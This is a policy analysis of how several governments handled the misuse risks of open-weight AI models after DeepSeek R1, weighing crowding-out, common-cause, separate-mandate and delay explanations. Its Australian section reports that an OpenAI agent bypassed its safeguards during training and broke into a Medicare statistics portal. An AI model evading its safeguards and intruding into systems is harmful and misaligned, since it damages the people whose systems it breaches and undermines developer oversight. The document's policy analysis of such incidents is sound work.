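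### Four explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding out: concern about China displaced concern about misuse | Work on misuse shrinks after January 2025, most of all where officials were busy with DeepSeek | The work stopped before R1, or shrank as much where nobody banned DeepSeek |
| Separate mandates: the officials who banned DeepSeek had no power over the publication of weights | Other departments deal with misuse at their own pace | A body with power over all developers acts only against Chinese ones |
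| Common cause: governments were already turning from safety to growth | The turn begins before R1, in countries with and without bans | Safety plans stay on course until R1 and then stop |
| Delay: concern about China later carried misuse into policy | Misuse enters policy through documents about China | Measures against misuse follow from events that have nothing to do with China |

More than one of these can be true of the same country. A government might drop a safety law to promote growth, ban DeepSeek through a different department, and start addressing misuse two years later because of a report about China.

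### How common the objection was before R1

If few people objected to open release on grounds of misuse before January 2025, DeepSeek could not have displaced much.

The misuse objection to open weights was common in the United States, but it had already failed to persuade policymakers to restrict them. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration received more than 300 public comments, and in July 2024 it advised the government not to restrict open weights but to monitor their risks. That September, California's governor vetoed a safety bill that Meta and others had opposed partly because they thought it would discourage open release.

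Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and the day DeepSeek released R1. His party had promised the repeal the previous summer, so he wasn't reacting to R1.

Concern about misuse is easy to find in Australian documents from 2024, but objections specifically to open release are much harder to find. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024) warned that AI "lowers the barriers for non-sophisticated actors" to commit cybercrime. *Mandatory Guardrails*, an advocacy group's account of its submission, welcomed the department's attention to weaponisation and loss of control. Its main complaint was that a single set of rules for every developer and user would regulate some too much and others too little.

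That November, the *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) of a Senate committee recommended that the government list general-purpose models, including large language models, as high-risk. The committee's chair, Tony Sheldon, named OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama as examples, according to Startup Daily. The recommendation treated all three alike, although only Llama's weights were public. In their *Dissenting report*, the opposition's members, McGrath and Reynolds, agreed that AI was an "unprecedented threat" to cyber security and privacy, but wanted rules that would not hold back jobs and productivity.

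Two months before R1, Australian politicians were considering rules that would have covered a capable American open-weight model. But they considered that model because it was general-purpose, and its published weights played no visible part in their reasoning.

### Canada's bill lapsed first

Canada's main AI bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have imposed duties on the makers and operators of "high-impact" systems. The government introduced it in 2022, and it was still before Parliament in September 2024, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. On 6 January 2025 Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister, and the governor general ended the parliamentary session at his request. All government bills that had not yet passed lapsed as a result, including the AI bill.

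The bill lapsed two weeks before DeepSeek released R1 and a month before the government's chief information officer sent his memo about DeepSeek, so concern about DeepSeek did not cause it to lapse. The immediate cause was a crisis in Trudeau's party, not a turn towards growth.

The bill might have done little about open weights anyway. The government explained in 2023 that publishing an open-source model would not by itself trigger the bill's duties, because a model alone was not a complete AI system. Canada had thus largely set aside the question of open release well before DeepSeek became a concern in Ottawa.

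DeepSeek could still have discouraged the next government from trying again, but that government gave economic reasons. In June 2025 the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". Canada also kept the AI safety institute it had opened in November 2024.

### Australia drops its guardrails

The timing of events in Australia fits crowding out better than the timing in Canada. In September 2024 the industry department proposed ten mandatory guardrails covering testing, transparency and accountability. It offered three ways to make them law: amending existing laws one field at a time, passing a framework law, or passing an Australian AI Act. The consultation closed on 4 October, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024), and the Senate committee backed the AI Act option in November. Home Affairs banned DeepSeek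 from federal systems in February 2025. By December the government had abandoned the guardrails.

Little besides this sequence of events suggests that concern about China crowded out concern about misuse. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on the economy, urged the government to pause the guardrails and to treat AI-specific rules as a last resort. The National AI Plan followed in December. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes the plan as favouring voluntary guidance and targeted changes to existing laws.

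The plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, does not mention DeepSeek, China or open weights. If ministers had given up rules on misuse in return for protection against Chinese AI, this chapter would have been a natural place to say so. Ministers instead promised an AI Safety Institute, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) had announced shortly before. The institute would study "upstream" risks, meaning what models can do and how developers build them.

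The chapter also records that Home Affairs, the department that had banned DeepSeek, was coordinating a group of agencies on synthetic biology and AI, one of the main misuse risks. This counts against the idea that officials could think only about China, though it doesn't prove that the department gave both subjects enough attention.

In Australia, Home Affairs was responsible for government devices and the industry department for the AI guardrails. That is enough to explain why the DeepSeek direction did not cover misuse such as bank robbery or bioweapons. But both departments answer to the same cabinet, which could have asked for advice on open weights after R1's release. The division of responsibilities also does not explain why the cabinet abandoned the guardrails.

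The government was also slow to respond to the Senate committee's proposals. It tabled its reply on 1 April 2026 (Australian Government, 2026), about sixteen months after the committee reported.

The Australian government changed course on 15 July 2026, when the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised national AI standards, with a law to go to Parliament in early 2027. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* shows that his speech dealt mostly with data centres' power and water, payment for artists and writers, and jobs. Albanese also warned against handing national security to "foreign monopolies", a phrase that fits American technology companies at least as well as Chinese ones.

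### Australia's safeguards after the OpenAI breach

By then an OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government website, but the government didn't know. The agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, on 18 June 2026. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the agent had bypassed its safeguards during training. OpenAI learned of the breach on 11 August and told the Australian authorities on 10 September, according to Kommersant (2026).

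On 10 November Albanese announced a new regulator and mandatory safety and security rules for frontier AI companies. McGuirk (2026), in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, reports that the rules would apply to every such company that wants to operate in Australia. The companies would have to:

- identify and manage serious risks;
- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
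- let independent evaluators test their models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents, including "misaligned behavior", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

White writes in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that developers would have to keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the tests, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

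The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. But the review asked it only to "consider" compulsory incident reporting and criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Albanese went further and promised to make incident reporting mandatory.

This episode is strong evidence against the delay explanation in Australia. The model that brought safety law back was American and its weights were private, so the cabinet did not need a Chinese example to be persuaded. Tony Burke had called the DeepSeek ban "country-agnostic", although it named one Chinese company. He now supported rules that would apply to companies from any country.

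Security officials were also worried about misuse before they heard about the breach. Insurance Business' *Australia's spy agency co-signs an urgent AI cyber warning* (2026) dates a joint warning about AI-powered attacks to June.

The planned rules, however, fit open weights poorly. A developer can't apply security controls to copies on other people's machines or report incidents that it never sees. Australian officials define frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge, so a free model a few months behind the leaders might fall outside the rules and still be able to break into a bank's computer systems. A developer in Beijing that only publishes files also may not "operate in Australia".

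The review's suggested "failure to prevent" offence has a similar gap. According to Information Age, it would apply when a company's model "engages in harmful conduct" and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. That fits OpenAI's agent well, but it is less clear that it covers a case where a thief downloads a model and tells it what to attack, or that a court would treat publishing the weights as a failure to take reasonable steps.

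Independent testing is the exception, because the AI Safety Institute can test published weights without the developer's help. But testing after release can't keep attackers from getting the model, and the law that would set up the scheme isn't due until 2027.

### Britain studied open weights but did not restrict them

Britain is a useful comparison because it did not impose a government-wide ban on DeepSeek in early 2025. If concern about China were the main reason other countries failed to act on open weights, we would expect Britain to have done more. It did more research, but it did not restrict open release either.

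In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government announced that it would legislate on the most powerful AI models, but it introduced no such bill in 2025. On 13 January 2025, a week before DeepSeek released R1, it published an action plan for using AI to speed up economic growth. The government therefore turned towards growth before R1, and Britain had no ban on Chinese models that could have drawn attention away from misuse. Both facts support the explanation that a common cause, rather than concern about China, reduced concern about misuse.

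That February the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute dropped subjects such as bias, kept its work on weapons and cyberattacks, and set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. In August 2025 its researchers and the non-profit EleutherAI published an experiment on open-weight models. They removed biology related to weapons from the training data, and the resulting models were much harder to retrain to give dangerous help. In 2026 AISI measured how well GLM-5.2 could hack and how far open models lagged behind closed ones.

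A turn towards growth thus did not have to end research on misuse, because an institute with staff and a clear task could continue it. But Britain's institute was more than a year old when R1 appeared, whereas Australia did not announce one until late 2025. Comparing the two countries therefore can't separate the effect of having no ban from the effect of having an established institute.

### South Korea and Taiwan

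South Korea's National Assembly passed a general AI law on 26 December 2024, nearly four weeks before DeepSeek released R1. Ministries blocked DeepSeek in February 2025, but the law still took effect on schedule in January 2026. This is direct evidence against crowding out, at least for safety policy in general.

South Korea's law was never a strong measure against open weights, though. It requires developers to assess and reduce risks only for models that took at least 10^26 computing operations to train. R1 took an estimated 3.3 × 10^24, about a thirtieth of that. Lawmakers had decided that very large models were the danger before DeepSeek showed how much a smaller training run could achieve.

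In Taiwan, suspicion of China increased attention to safeguards. The government banned DeepSeek because it was Chinese. Its cyber security institute then tested the downloaded weights and found they resisted jailbreaks poorly. By November 2025, the National Security Bureau was warning that Chinese models could write attack code. The delay explanation predicts this sequence, which took less than a year.

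Taiwan still based its restrictions on where a model came from. Its procurement rule excluded DeepSeek by name, and the bureau inspected only Chinese products. The concern about safeguards gave officials another reason to restrict Chinese models but did not lead to a general rule about capable open weights.

### The House committees' report

The fullest official attempt to link concern about China with concern about misuse was a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, published it on 20 November 2026. In the headline of its announcement, the Select Committee said China was trying to get those companies "addicted".

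The committees began the investigation in April 2026 and obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees examined where the Chinese models came from, their data and training, possible unauthorised distillation, and how companies acquire them. They also asked whether American companies had a good alternative to cheap Chinese models. The description of the inquiry's focus does not mention criminals who might use the weights.

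The chairmen's foreword starts with dependence and the comparison with Huawei. The House Homeland Security Committee recalls that the House intelligence committee warned about Huawei's equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Drones from the Chinese company DJI spread the same way to police departments, farms and power companies before Washington restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025. The chairmen expect AI models to follow the same path.

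They argue that Beijing intends this. China's cabinet has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a Chinese state academy have written about combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". State funds and subsidised computing help the developers bear heavy losses. The chairmen see signs that the developers are starting to make customers pay, such as stricter licences for large users.

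The foreword then turns to misuse, citing GLM-5.3 and the South Korean bank breaches, which it calls "an early warning". The inquiry had begun before both GLM-5.3's release in August and the breaches in late September and early October. A month before the report, the House Select Committee on China publicised the Homeland Security order in *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The order's listed reasons did not include misuse by criminals.

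This timing supports the delay explanation for the United States. An inquiry into dependence on China was already under way when strong evidence of misuse emerged, and the chairmen added that evidence to their case. Trump's AI Action Plan had a similar effect earlier. It directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and those evaluations became some of the best public evidence on what open weights can do.

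But the two halves of the chairmen's argument need different remedies. Replacing every Chinese model DoorDash runs would not reduce the number of thieves who have GLM-5.3. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese model developer, so they weren't directly funding the next Chinese model. Widespread use may still help those developers a little by attracting investors and talent.

The chairmen also consulted American frontier AI developers, many of which compete with free Chinese models. That is a reason to look closely at which models the recommendations would restrict.

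### Would the recommendations cover an American model?

The report makes 12 recommendations. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes five of them, and the committees' headings indicate the subjects of others. The table applies these recommendations to an American open-weight model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3.

| Recommendation or heading | Would it cover the American model? | Likely effect on misuse |
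|---|---|---|
| Build an American open-weight initiative | Yes, by encouraging companies to make and publish it | Could increase misuse, if the model is good at hacking |
| Set a standard for where models come from | Perhaps, but the model would presumably meet it | None |
| Create an AI bill of materials, a list of the AI components in a product | Probably, if the list includes every model | Very little: criminals won't keep one |
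| Bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions | No | Almost none |
| Evaluate Chinese models systematically | No | Useful as a warning to defenders |
| Share threat information and strengthen defences | Probably, since a defence can work whichever model the attacker uses | Fewer attacks would succeed |
| Impose costs on illicit extraction | Only if its maker had copied another company's model | May delay some later models |
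| Set durable rules and work with allies | Depends on the rules | Potentially large, if they include tests before release |

Nothing Smalley describes would make an American developer test its model for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights. The threat-sharing measures are the most promising against misuse, and the committees give them about five pages, more than any other group of measures. Threat sharing would help a bank whether the attacker used a Chinese or an American model.

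The chairmen's argument supports a stricter standard. To show how dangerous GLM-5.3 is, they compare it with Mythos Preview, which they describe as an American model "deemed too dangerous for general release". If that level of hacking ability makes a Chinese model too dangerous to give away, the same is true of an American one. The committees could require any model supported by their open-weight initiative to score below Mythos Preview in hacking tests. They would then have to admit that the American alternative might be less capable than the Chinese model it was supposed to replace.

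Supporters of the report tend to value its argument about competition. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley the report was important because it explained the risk of the United States not competing seriously in cheap open models. Congress was already advancing a September bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

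In 2024 the US government studied the risks of open weights from any country. By late 2026 Congress was treating those risks mainly as a problem with Chinese models. This shift is the closest any of these countries came to letting concern about China crowd out concern about misuse. Concern about misuse persisted in Washington and probably grew after GLM-5.3, but it became narrower, because the proposed restrictions left out American models that could do the same harm.

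### Weighing the explanations

The table separates facts that count against crowding out from questions that nobody has answered.

| Country | Evidence against crowding out | What remains unknown | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | The AI bill lapsed two weeks before R1 | Whether DeepSeek discouraged a new bill | Political accident, then the turn to growth |
| Australia | Home Affairs worked on biological misuse too; an American model brought safety law back | Why the cabinet dropped the guardrails, and whether it discussed open weights after R1 | Common cause, with separate mandates behind the wording of the ban |
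| Britain | It restricted nobody's open weights despite having no general ban on DeepSeek | Whether a ban would have weakened AISI's work | Common cause |
| South Korea | The AI law took effect on schedule after the bans | Whether officials ever considered a rule for smaller open models | Separate mandates |
| Taiwan | The ban led to tests of the weights | Whether weak safeguards alone would have led to a restriction | Delay |
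| United States | Officials rejected limits on open weights six months before R1 | Whether the AI Action Plan's focus on Chinese models took staff away from testing others | Common cause at first, then delay |

The most widely supported explanation is a common cause. Özcan and colleagues compared the European Union, the United States, China and Britain and found no commonly adopted standard for when developers should release advanced models openly. Concern about Chinese companies can't plausibly explain why Beijing neglected the question. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* similarly describes governments "from Brussels to Beijing" as promoting openness while leaving its main risks unaddressed.

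Desire for growth can be too convenient as a common cause, however, since almost every government wants growth. It explains Britain well because the action plan came before R1. It explains Australia less well, because the government dropped the guardrails ten months after banning DeepSeek, and DeepSeek itself may have strengthened the case for growth. R1 suggested that a company could build an excellent model for much less money than people had assumed, and ministers who wanted a share of that success might have become more reluctant to regulate. If so, a Chinese model did weaken safety policy, but by raising ministers' economic ambitions rather than their fear of Beijing.

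The weaker form of crowding out, in which ministers and their staff had less time to consider misuse, remains possible wherever the dates don't rule it out. Public documents rarely record how officials divide their time. The Australian government has not released its full review of the OpenAI breach, and cabinet papers from 2025 will stay closed for years.

Researchers could still test the claim with public material. They could count how often consultation submissions from 2024, 2025 and 2026 object to open release, and whether those objections name Chinese models, American ones or both. They could also use staff numbers and published evaluations from the safety institutes to check whether work on American open weights fell as work on Chinese ones rose. If it fell in Britain as well as Australia, the DeepSeek bans would be a less likely cause. A fall only in countries whose governments had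 banned DeepSeek would be the first good evidence that concern about China had crowded out concern about misuse.
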